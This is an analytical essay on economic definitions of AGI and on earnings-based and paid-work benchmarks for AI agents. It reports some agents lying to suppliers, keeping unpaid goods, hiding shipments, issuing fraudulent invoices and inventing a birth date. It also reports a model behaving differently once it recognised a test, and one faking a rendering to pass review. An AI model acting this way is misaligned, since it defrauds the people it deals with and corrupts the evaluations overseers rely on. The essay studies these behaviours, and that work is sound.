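Some people choose economic measures because they care more about what AI does to society than about what kind of mind it has. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman (2023) proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. He wanted to know what the AI could do in the world, not "whether the machine is intelligent as such". He expected AI to pass long before AGI arrived, so treating a pass as proof of AGI goes beyond his claim.

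Aguilera Briones thinks the best defence of economic definitions is that they measure what society cares about. But he objects that economic value is not a cognitive property, and that a definition based on it should not be treated as a direct measurement of cognition.

Davis's work for the OECD gives another reason to measure economic effects directly. A new technology often transforms a whole process instead of taking over one person's part in it, so measuring AI's human-level abilities may be useless for predicting whether it will replace workers. But if those abilities are a poor guide to whether a machine will replace workers, the fact that it has replaced them is also weak evidence that it has those abilities. The argument therefore supports having a separate economic measure but weakens the case for using that measure as a test of intelligence.

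In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AGI is useful even as a milestone. They grant that the definition in OpenAI's charter is "potentially very useful" to people interested in AI's effects, but argue that it describes the state of the world rather than an AI system. For example, however capable an AI is, it can't do everything a medical researcher does unless society lets it run large experiments on people. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. In *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports a different reason to expect a limited effect, that most jobs aren't worth automating.

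These are good objections to treating one date as the day everything changes, but they are weaker against tracking AI's progress in stages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by the policy research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when widespread products use it, and when it has measurable effects on society. American manufacturing took two to four decades to show broad productivity gains from electricity, though RAND notes that software can spread much faster. Safety measures are needed as soon as a dangerous capability exists, whereas labour and education policy can follow the economic effects. Economic definitions based on feasibility can give early warning, while those based on adoption can confirm that the effects have arrived.

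### Forecasts that someone can settle

Questions about jobs or income at least look more manageable than whether a machine is "truly intelligent", because nobody can say what event would settle a bet on that. Brooks calls it "murky" what an agent must do to count as generally intelligent, so he picks two specific applications to make the question more coherent, though he says he could just as well have chosen others. Similarly, Adams and colleagues thought human intelligence too varied for anyone to build a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI, so they adopted Nilsson's goal as a pragmatic one they could agree on.

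RAND also defines AGI mainly by economically valuable work, because this emphasises measurable performance. But its definition requires human-level performance on most such work "across a wide range of domains", a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's charter. The phrase would be unnecessary if doing most valuable work guaranteed breadth.

Questions about jobs are also hard to settle, even once someone has decided what "most" means. Goldfeder and colleagues say that nobody can assess OpenAI's definition because the set of tasks keeps growing. Narayanan and Kapoor say that no simulation could convincingly reproduce the mess of real workplaces, so we won't know whether AI can do the work until it has spread everywhere. A forecaster can reduce these problems by fixing the tasks, the date and the judges in advance, as the Forecasting Research Institute tried to do.

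Income is easier to check than the ability to do jobs, but that doesn't make it a measure of intelligence. The number of computers in the world in 2040 would also make a good forecasting question, though it doesn't measure intelligence. Ease of checking is therefore a reason to use economic definitions as milestones, but not as tests of intelligence.

### AGI as the name of a product

*AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, by a physicist who blogs as 4gravitons, makes the most direct case for treating AGI as an economic idea. The post is a response to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things released. Vallor thinks intelligence is a range of separate capabilities and that "general intelligence" refers to nothing real.

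The physicist largely agrees, but thinks AGI still makes sense as a product, like a word processor. Everyone knows what a word processor is, and offices changed radically once they had them, even though "processing words" is not one scientific ability and we still pay people to write. Similarly, AGI would be a machine that can do so many intellectual tasks that people use it instead of hiring someone.

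Many people do not define AGI this way. Writing for Microsoft in 2025, Suleyman described it as AI that can match human performance at all tasks (quoted in *Pathways to AGI*). Even some economists define it by capability. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) take AGI to mean consistently high performance across domains, so they can ask separately how progress towards it would affect labour income. According to Ng, the public expects AGI to be as intelligent as people and also able to do most or all knowledge work. So when a company announces AGI, much of its audience will take this as a claim about intelligence.

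If the physicist is right, an economic definition is not a test of intelligence and doesn't need to be defended as one. 4gravitons says the product would not have some scientific general intelligence. But the prediction that a single package will cover so much work depends on the claim that many intellectual tasks "come bundled together". A general ability is one possible explanation for the bundling, which leads back to the argument from variety.

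AI's uneven abilities suggest that the abilities associated with general intelligence don't come in a tight bundle. According to a passage quoted in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, the choice of definition once seemed unimportant. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, its abilities have turned out to be highly uneven.

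### Does the label matter?

Defenders of economic definitions can also drop the word "intelligent". A machine that could do all paid work would matter just as much if we refused to call it intelligent. Morris and colleagues argue similarly that whether a machine can think is "orthogonal" to what it can do, and that what it can do is easier to measure and more important for judging its impact. They still doubt that economic value captures everything we mean by intelligence. Aguilera Briones describes a blunter version of the argument, in which a machine does expert work across a wide range of paid tasks and asking for more looks like "metaphysics obstructing an obvious practical fact".

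This is correct as a point about importance. A government that expects mass unemployment should prepare for it without waiting for philosophers to agree. But the defence applies equally to a thousand unconnected programs that do a thousand jobs, so someone who relies on it can't also present the same result as proof of general intelligence.

The AGI label also affects what people do. Ng has seen talk of imminent AGI lead high-school students to avoid certain fields and chief executives to misjudge which projects to invest in. The label could also mislead people about safety. RAND points out that a system might meet an economic definition of AGI without autonomously pursuing goals in the way that raises safety concerns, and that dangerous abilities in hacking or biology might arrive before AGI under any definition.

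The defence depends largely on the definition covering all paid work. That includes scientific research and the new occupations that Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, expects people to find as machines take over the old ones. A machine would therefore have to handle tasks that did not exist when it was built, unless its makers could produce new specialist machines as quickly as new occupations appeared. OpenAI's charter and Mann's test both require less than all paid work, so a machine could meet either standard and still fail at every new job.

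## What does earning money on a crowd platform show?

Income from a crowd platform is a lower bar than OpenAI's charter or Mann's test, because a machine can earn it by doing only one kind of work. It is also much easier to check, because the platform records the income and nobody has to decide what "most" jobs means or how to weight them. Earnings tests, which use money as the score, now range from lists of priced tasks to shops that AI agents run with real cash.

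### How the platforms pay

On Mechanical Turk, a client posts a batch of small tasks at a fixed price each. A worker picks one, completes it on a web page and submits it, and the client either approves the work and pays or rejects it. A worker whose submission is rejected loses the payment and may also lose access to future tasks, because clients can restrict a batch to workers with a high approval rate. Amazon also charges the client a fee.

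*Tur[k]ingBench* (Xu, Kordi and colleagues, 2024) contains 158 Mechanical Turk tasks, mostly ones that the researchers and their collaborators had posted over the years. Workers had to paraphrase sentences, check facts, judge the sentiment of a text or answer questions about images. The average page had about 16 boxes and buttons for entering answers.

Upwork handles larger projects. A client describes a job and a budget, freelancers send bids, and the client chooses among them by price, ratings and past work. Upwork keeps a share of what the freelancer earns.

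An AI agent can't simply sign up for Mechanical Turk or Upwork, because both tie accounts to real identities. Mechanical Turk's terms have also long required workers to use their own judgement instead of scripts or robots. Upwork is more permissive about AI tools, but a person or company has to hold the account and take responsibility for the work.

### The parts of an income

A worker's profit on either platform depends on four quantities:

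profit = tasks attempted × (share accepted × price − cost per attempt)

On Upwork, the number of tasks a worker attempts depends on how many bids they win. An AI agent incurs computing costs on every attempt, including the ones that clients reject.

Suppose a bot can only label images. It earns 5 cents for each approved task, clients approve 90% of its work, and each attempt costs 1 cent. Its average profit is 3.5 cents per attempt, or $3,500 on 100,000 tasks. A second system attempts 20 projects of different kinds, such as a logo, a tax spreadsheet and a translation. Each project pays $200 if the client accepts it. Clients accept 30% of them, and each attempt costs $50. The system earns an average of $60 per attempt, so its profit is $10 per attempt, or $200 in total.

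Succeeding at six different projects is much better evidence of generality than producing 90,000 correct labels, but the labeling bot earns 17.5 times as much. Small changes in the market also affect the two systems very differently.

| Change | Labelling bot | Project agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3,500 | $200 |
| Platform takes 10% of the worker's pay | $3,050 | $80 |
| Prices fall by 20% | $2,600 | −$40 |
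| Computing costs halve | $4,000 | $700 |
| Clients accept a tenth more of the work | $3,950 | $320 |

Neither system gets better at its work except in the last row. For the project agent, that improvement is worth much less than cheaper computing. A fall in the prices paid for its work turns its profit into a loss.

Luck also affects the project agent's earnings more than the bot's. If each of the agent's 20 projects has an independent 30% chance of acceptance, it makes a profit 58% of the time, breaks even 18% of the time and loses money 24% of the time. The bot's total would vary by only a few dollars. An earnings test is therefore most reliable for systems that repeat one task thousands of times.

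### Tasks with price tags

Some researchers test models on priced freelance tasks outside the platform. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark contains over 1,400 software tasks from Upwork, for which clients had offered a total of $1 million. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (Noever and McKee, 2025) reports that the tasks ranged from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features, and that some required the model to choose between design proposals, as a manager would. The best model in OpenAI's original study solved about 26% of the coding tasks and 45% of the management tasks, and the tasks it solved were worth roughly $400,000 in total.

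No client paid that money, and the model did not have to win bids or build up ratings. This removes many of the market's distortions, but each task still counts in proportion to its price, so the largest feature counts as much as 640 of the smallest bug fixes, whether or not it takes 640 times as much ability.

Noever and McKee built a cheaper test on the same idea. They turned job adverts from another platform, Freelancer.com, into 1,115 short programming tasks with automatic checks, and trained a statistical model to predict each task's price from its skill tags. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, solved 877 of the tasks for a notional $1.52 million, almost four times what the best model had made on SWE-Lancer.

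The difference comes from the tasks, which Noever and McKee compare to easy or medium coding exercises, each with one clearly stated goal. They warn that their results are probably too optimistic about an AI freelancer. Their dollar figures also conflict. They give a mean price of $306, which would make 1,115 tasks worth about $341,000, but they put the total at about $1.6 million.

Their results do show how payment rules can magnify a difference in ability. A model earned a task's price only if its program passed every check, usually four per task. Claude 3.5 Haiku passed 94% of the checks and the weakest model, Mistral 7B, passed 79%. But Claude completed 79% of the tasks and Mistral only 42.5%, so Claude earned more than twice as much.

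Xu and colleagues scored models by how closely their answers matched those of the original crowd workers, not by how much money they earned. The best model they tested in 2024, a version of GPT-4 that could see the page, scored 41.7%, even though the researchers told it which boxes to fill in and left out the 17 hardest tasks. Models have improved so much since then that this figure is mainly of historical interest.

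A program that did nothing scored 7.8%, because some tasks, such as correcting a sentence that has no mistakes, need no changes. That program could collect payments on Mechanical Turk. The scoring would also penalize a model for being right where the crowd workers were wrong.

### Simulated shops

Running a business, unlike completing separate tasks, requires an agent to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson built *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test whether AI agents could stay coherent over long periods. The agents ran a simulated vending machine, and although each step was easy, their performance often deteriorated over time. Backlund and Petersson were trying to isolate one ability, so a high score was never meant to establish general intelligence.

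*Vending-Bench 2*, the current version from Andon Labs, gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as possible, and scores it by its final bank balance. The agent finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the vending machine's location. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds.

GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Running Astra for a year of simulated trading cost $810 in fees, and running Sol cost $104. Those fees do not count against the score.

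Income and broader measures of ability can rank models differently. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into an index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Vending-Bench 2, Fable 5.1 made $5,422 and GPT-5.6 Sol made $9,619. Fable's lead on the index is small, but it gives no reason to expect Sol to make 77% more money.

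Running a shop may not require a general system. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a network of 20 vending machines over 180 days, with 40,000 yuan in starting cash and 1,372 products to choose from. It based much of the customer demand on real sales records. It tested five AI models and a fixed program that used standard inventory rules, including a formula from the 1950s.

The formula compares the profit lost when a product sells out with the cost of having a unit left over. If a missed sale costs 3 yuan and an unsold unit costs 1 yuan, the program stocks enough to meet demand 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of the time. Under other rules, the program refilled the machines weekly and tried small price changes, keeping those that made more money.

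The program finished with 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000, but the other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. A pass mark of 200,000 yuan would pass a program that can't read an email and fail four models that can also write software and discuss history. Chess has the same problem as a test. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program in all three of its runs, so narrow methods don't always win, but income is a poor test of generality if they win even sometimes.

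AutoVend also shows how much income can vary by chance. Shi and colleagues ran each model three times from the same starting conditions. Kimi K3's results averaged 92,000 yuan with a standard deviation of 42,000, so one lucky run could have moved it up the ranking.

All 15 runs made money, but this did not mean that the agents were learning. In 13 of the runs, assets grew more slowly per day near the end than near the beginning, although changing conditions may explain part of that. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to load more of a product than the warehouse held, corrected the mistake, and then made the same four impossible requests five days later.

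### Lying and outsourcing

Some of the money on Vending-Bench 2 came from deception. In one run, a supplier charging Claude Opus 5.5 $1.35 per soda refused to lower the price to $1.00. The model then told a second supplier that it already paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had clearly made the number up, so misremembered prices did not count.

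Lying well can take intelligence, so these cases don't show that the models lacked it. GPT-6 Astra also came first without telling any lies that Andon Labs could find. But deception weakens the usual argument for earnings tests, that clients pay only for work they value. A dishonest agent may earn more than an equally able honest one.

An agent can also make money by hiring people to do work it cannot do itself. Suppose it wins 20 projects at $200 each and pays a person $120 to do each one. If clients accept 90% of the results, the agent makes a profit of $1,200, six times as much as the project agent that did its own work. Choosing good subcontractors is a real skill, but the logo and the tax spreadsheet would be evidence of human abilities.

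Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a website where AI agents can already hire people for physical tasks. The article does not show that any agent has made a profit this way, and its author earned nothing in two days.

### Real customers

In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic moved the vending business out of simulation and had an AI agent run a small shop. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the agent could research suppliers, handle requests and manage stock, but that the first phase was not profitable because its mistakes and the discounts customers talked it into added up. The second phase went better, but the agent got a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles all at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

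By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven AI-run vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. The agents made all the business decisions, but Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) notes that they could pay the company's staff to restock the machines and do other physical jobs. A machine's profits therefore depend on the price and quality of that help as well as the agent's decisions.

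Agents did much worse when they had to find customers for themselves. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave seven models $300 each, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, the agents had spent about $360 on transactions and $2,800 on computing and had earned no revenue. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent so much email that service providers blocked it, then invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once, but if a few recipients had paid first, Qwen would have earned the most of the seven models without doing any work for customers.

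Suleyman's test, turning $100,000 into $1 million, would require much more. The AI would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns, although people could approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents. In July 2023 he thought an AI might be able to do this in as little as two years.

The nearest public trial so far is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results, from December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account, a browser and email. The rules banned cold outreach and required delivery within 24 hours.

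All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra won without selling anything because it spent little on advertising. A program that did nothing would have kept its $1,000 and beaten every model. Fable brought in $698, mostly from energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, but spent more than that on advertising. Someone choosing an agent to run a shop might still reasonably prefer Fable to Astra.

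The losses are weak evidence of a lack of ability, because few human founders would make a profit in their first 77 hours either. A better comparison is the share of people who bought something after clicking on an advert. Faisal gives Fable's rate as 1.7%, against about 4% for a typical business run by people. That suggests a weakness in selling, though Fable's rate is based on only 11 sales.

Even a pass on Suleyman's test could come from luck if enough agents tried. Suppose 100 agents each put their whole $100,000 into one fashionable product, with an independent 5% chance of a tenfold return. There is a 99.4% chance that at least one reaches $1 million, even if none can tell a good product from a bad one. The public would probably hear only about any winners.

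### Why an able system may earn little

A person with general intelligence can fail to earn money on a crowd platform, as an Ars Technica reporter did on RentAHuman. Low earnings may simply mean that little work was available, and AI agents face further obstacles unrelated to ability.

The most direct obstacle to earning is a ban. An agent that obeys Mechanical Turk's rule against automated work will earn nothing there, however intelligent it is. Identity checks can have a similar effect. In the Make Me a Million-Bench trial, Fable refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, while Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Such refusals can reduce an agent's earnings, and a test that counts only money will score them as incompetence.

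New workers also have no ratings. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated freelance market in which AI agents bid for jobs and build up reputations. The market ranks bids with this formula, plus some random variation:

score = reputation^0.6 × (bid ÷ budget)^−0.4

Suppose an established agent with a reputation of 0.9 bids the full $200 for a project. An equally skilled newcomer with a reputation of 0.5 would have to bid about $83 to get the same score. At that price, the project agent from the earlier example would lose about $500 on its 20 projects instead of making $200.

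Competition can push prices down for everyone. When Chiu and colleagues let agents see the previous round's winning bids, the agents undercut one another and spent less time training, and prices kept falling. If many copies of a capable AI entered the same market, competition among them might leave each earning almost nothing.

Tactics affect income as well. In the main experiments, the quality of each agent's work was set by a simulated skill level, so the models' real ability to do the jobs made no difference. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, earned slightly more than GPT-5, mostly by bidding low. In a separate experiment, prompting an agent to think about its own skills, its rivals and its long-term plans gave it 1.5 times the market share that standard prompts did, with the same underlying model. Bidding well takes judgement, but the income it brings in is not evidence of skill at the work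 itself.

An agent may also do badly because it realises it is being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026), a Chinese news item, relayed Andon Labs' account of how Fable 5.2 came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. The model recognised the benchmark and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps, so it placed only small orders and missed out on wholesale prices. It was partly right, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and bankruptcies. Weeks later, the same model made 11 of the 12 sales in the trial with real customers. The two tests differ in too many ways to prove that suspicion caused the low score, but the model is clearly better at business than its twelfth place suggests.

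### Can the test be repaired?

A limit on how many tasks of each type can count would prevent the labelling bot from scoring high by repeating one type of task. If the limit were 100, the bot's score would drop from $3,500 to $3.50, and the project agent would keep its $200. But the limit's effect depends on what counts as a type. If labelling cats, cars and clouds were three types, a developer could find a thousand such types and bring the bot's score back to $3,500.

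Requiring different types of work is a stronger remedy. Chiu and colleagues found that variety makes it harder for one agent to dominate a market. They measured inequality between agents with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all earn the same and close to 1 when one earns almost everything. The coefficient fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64, partly because agents could specialise in different niches. A varied market can therefore still consist entirely of specialists. The test would have to require one system to reach a minimum score in every type of work, so that high earnings in one could not make up for failure in another.

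Examiners could also control for market conditions by fixing the price of each task and giving every system the same account and ratings. They could report computing costs separately, disqualify income from deception, and make developers disclose any human help. Repeated runs would reduce the effect of luck, and comparisons with a do-nothing program and a simple rule-based one would show whether the task needed much intelligence. Developers could still train a system on every type of work in the test unless the examiners also kept the tasks secret.

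These changes would make the test much more informative about ability, but they would also remove most of what made it an earnings test. If prices, ratings and costs are all fixed, a system's income is just the number of tasks clients accept multiplied by prices the examiners chose. It would be simpler to report the share of work accepted, as the Remote Labor Index does when it compares AI's work on freelance projects with that of the professionals who originally did them.

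## How well do AI systems do on benchmarks of paid work?

A paid-work benchmark is much like the repaired earnings test. Its designers choose a fixed set of tasks taken from paid work or modelled on it, and graders judge the AI's work. SWE-Lancer covers software, and newer benchmarks cover many more occupations. Scores on several of the newer ones rose quickly in 2026, but scores vary so much between benchmarks that no single score shows what share of paid work AI can do.

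### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is the closest of these benchmarks to a crowd platform. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that professionals had already completed. Of these, 207 came from freelancers the researchers hired through Upwork to supply samples of past work (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The others included commissioned pieces and digital work that the researchers found online. The projects range from product animations and floor plans to musical arrangements and web games. They took the professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and typically cost a few hundred dollars.

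The AI receives the client's brief and any input files and must produce the finished work. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. If most of them judge it at least as good as the professional's, the project counts as automated. The automation rate is the share of projects that count as automated.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried giving evaluators a detailed checklist for each project. They found that a design could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards, so they switched to an overall judgement with a written justification.

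The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable. Nearly every project failed in the first round of tests, and two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94.2% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues provided a better safeguard by auditing every piece of AI work that evaluators had marked as a success.

Most early failures fell well short of acceptable work. The evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI's submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. Failures included a video that lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple data visualisation.

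RLI also reports the dollar value of the projects each system completes, and ranking systems by value can give a different order than ranking them by number of projects. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 but earned less, $858 against $1,180. Manus, the best agent in the first round, completed 2.5% of the projects, but these accounted for only 1.2% of the total value.

### From six projects to ninety-nine

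The best automation rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figure from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic also lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects as the next best of these models. With 240 projects, the margin of error on Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% is about six percentage points either way, so luck in the choice of projects can't explain the gap.

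Some reports, such as the newsletter Import AI (2026), put Fable 5's July score at 16.1% instead of 15.8%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. Fable 5 had passed 35 of those 218, or 16.1%, and would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the rest. The final score of 15.8% implies that it passed three of the remaining 22.

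Between October 2025 and July 2026, the models improved, and the systems also got more time, better tools and larger budgets. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, report that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the first systems' budget as $30 per project. By July, each system had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when it needed one, and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which cost more to run.

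The July systems also used a second AI agent as a critic. After the first agent did the work, the critic opened the files, took screenshots and checked the work against the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised the work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

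Better tools and larger budgets probably explain some of the gain, but not most of it. Brand and Burnham note that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, even though it had much better software and a longer time limit than the first systems. In July, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Anthropic's Claude Code with a critic, and Fable 5 scored almost twice as high, though its larger budget makes the comparison imperfect.

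A person who checks a draft before sending it is using their own intelligence, and the same seems true of an AI system that uses a critic built from the same kind of model. If the developers had written a separate checking program for each kind of project, some of the intelligence would be theirs. The critic that the Center for AI Safety describes works from the client's brief, so it doesn't make the system any narrower.

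A pass-or-fail rule can also magnify a modest difference in ability, as in Noever and McKee's test. Suppose every project has ten requirements and the AI must meet all of them to pass. If it meets each requirement 84% of the time, independently of the others, it passes 17% of projects. If it meets each one 92% of the time, it passes 43%. Real projects are messier, but the jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 could reflect an improvement of roughly this size in meeting individual requirements. For the same reason, a system can be fairly good at most parts of most projects while its automation rate is still close to zero.

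### Passing without saving money

A high automation rate doesn't guarantee a profit, because failed attempts also cost money. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 limit on each of the 240 projects in July, its 38 successes would have cost $36,000, or about $947 each, while the average project was worth about $600. The real cost was lower, because the Center for AI Safety chose the limit so that most projects would finish below it.

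RLI measures savings with "autoflation", which leaves out the cost of failed attempts. For each project, it uses the cost of the professional or of an AI system that succeeded, whichever is lower, and then calculates how far the total cost of all the projects has fallen. Suppose four projects cost $200 each when people do them. An AI system costs $50 per project and succeeds at one. Autoflation counts $50 for that project and $600 for the other three, a saving of 19% on the original $800. But a client who tried the AI on all four would pay $200 for the attempts and $600 for people to do the three it failed. That comes to $800, so the client would save nothing and would also have to check all of the AI's work.

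Autoflation measures how much someone would save if they knew in advance which projects the AI could do. Like income, it depends on prices as well as ability, so the automation rate is better evidence of what a system can do.

### Who can judge the work?

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the evaluators with an AI judge. The judge opened and inspected both pieces of work in real applications, then decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted its pass threshold until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier models, then applied it to two newer ones.

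| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it passed two to three times as many projects from the newer models as it should have. An AI judge can therefore be useful for comparing models but unreliable for measuring how much work they can do.

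One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. A client wanted floor plans and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on the 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and examine the geometry, and AI systems are still weak at operating that kind of software. As AI systems get better at producing work that looks right, a judge with the same weaknesses may overrate them more.

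Human evaluators have limits too. On RLI, they spent an average of 11.4 minutes judging a project that had taken a professional 29 hours. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how evaluators avoid being swayed by superficial features, beyond the instruction to think like a reasonable client. A client ordering tiles from a floor plan might find mistakes that an evaluator would miss in an 11-minute review.

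Outsiders can't easily check results on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) because 230 of its projects are private to stop developers from training on them. Epoch AI's directory entry for the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*, labels it "Not enough info" instead of rating its quality.

The scoring method can change which model comes first even when the tasks stay the same. Anthropic reports two kinds of score on AA-Briefcase, another benchmark of knowledge work. Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders use a rubric, a list of things the work should contain. Opus 5.5 leads narrowly, by 1,800 points to 1,785, on a rating based on direct comparisons between models' work.

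### Longer projects were not harder

The Center for AI Safety grouped RLI projects by how long they had taken people, to test whether longer projects were harder for AI systems. Success rates did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything they rose slightly. Evaluators such as METR rely on the idea that longer tasks are harder when they describe a model by the length of the software tasks it can complete.

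AI still could not do some tasks that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game by playing it. Current models took minutes to do other work that takes people hours, such as digital art or coding. A person might spend 30 hours on an animation because it has hundreds of small details to draw, but the number of details doesn't slow down a model that can write code to draw them all.

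The hours in a benchmark therefore measure the human labour that AI might replace, not how difficult the work is for a machine or how long the machine can stay on task. Passing an RLI project that takes a person 60 hours is not evidence that an AI could work unsupervised for that long.

This also makes it harder to generalise from a score. On RLI, a system's success at a project that takes people a week is weak evidence that it can do one that takes them an hour. A short test could replace a long one if every system found the same projects hard, because an AI that passed the difficult projects would probably pass the easy ones too.

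### Office work

Two other benchmarks, compared in Brand and Burnham's review, test mostly office work. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations with a lot of digital work, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a quote for a medical equipment client or compiling a report on an insurance claim from investigators' notes. Mercor's APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

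| | RLI | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Source | Past projects, mostly from Upwork freelancers | Experts in 44 occupations | Bankers, consultants and lawyers |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Grader | Human evaluators | Human experts | An AI with a rubric |
| To pass | Match or beat the professional's work | Match or beat the professional's work | Get the facts in the rubric right |
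| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

GDPval's expert graders compare a professional's work with an AI's and choose the one they prefer or declare a tie. The 74% is the share of comparisons that GPT-5.2 Pro won (60%) or tied (14%). If it were only as good as the professionals and tied as often, it would have won 43%, and so won or tied 57%. The graders preferred its work more than twice as often as they preferred the professional's.

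In the same month, the best system on RLI passed only 4% of projects. Brand and Burnham suggest two reasons: RLI projects take people longer, and AI models are generally weaker with images, sound and video than with text. Longer projects later turned out not to be harder, which makes the second reason more convincing. The two benchmarks largely measured different skills, and AI systems developed one set long before the other.

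GDPval has a small flaw that could inflate scores over time. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of its tasks require work written from the perspective of a date that has now passed. One requires a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, but a model with web access can now look up what happened.

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares each model's work with other models' work instead of a professional's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Opus 5.5 still led Fable 5.2 on this version in November. But on RLI, Fable 5.2 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz considers that gain important because it shows that Fable 5.2 can do tasks that no AI could do before.

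APEX-Agents puts more emphasis on finding the right information. For each task, the AI works in a file system full of irrelevant documents, duplicates and half-finished projects. One task is to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law. The relevant files are mixed with files about another client and about other countries' laws. The designers also used AI to help make the tasks harder, which may have made them less like ordinary work.

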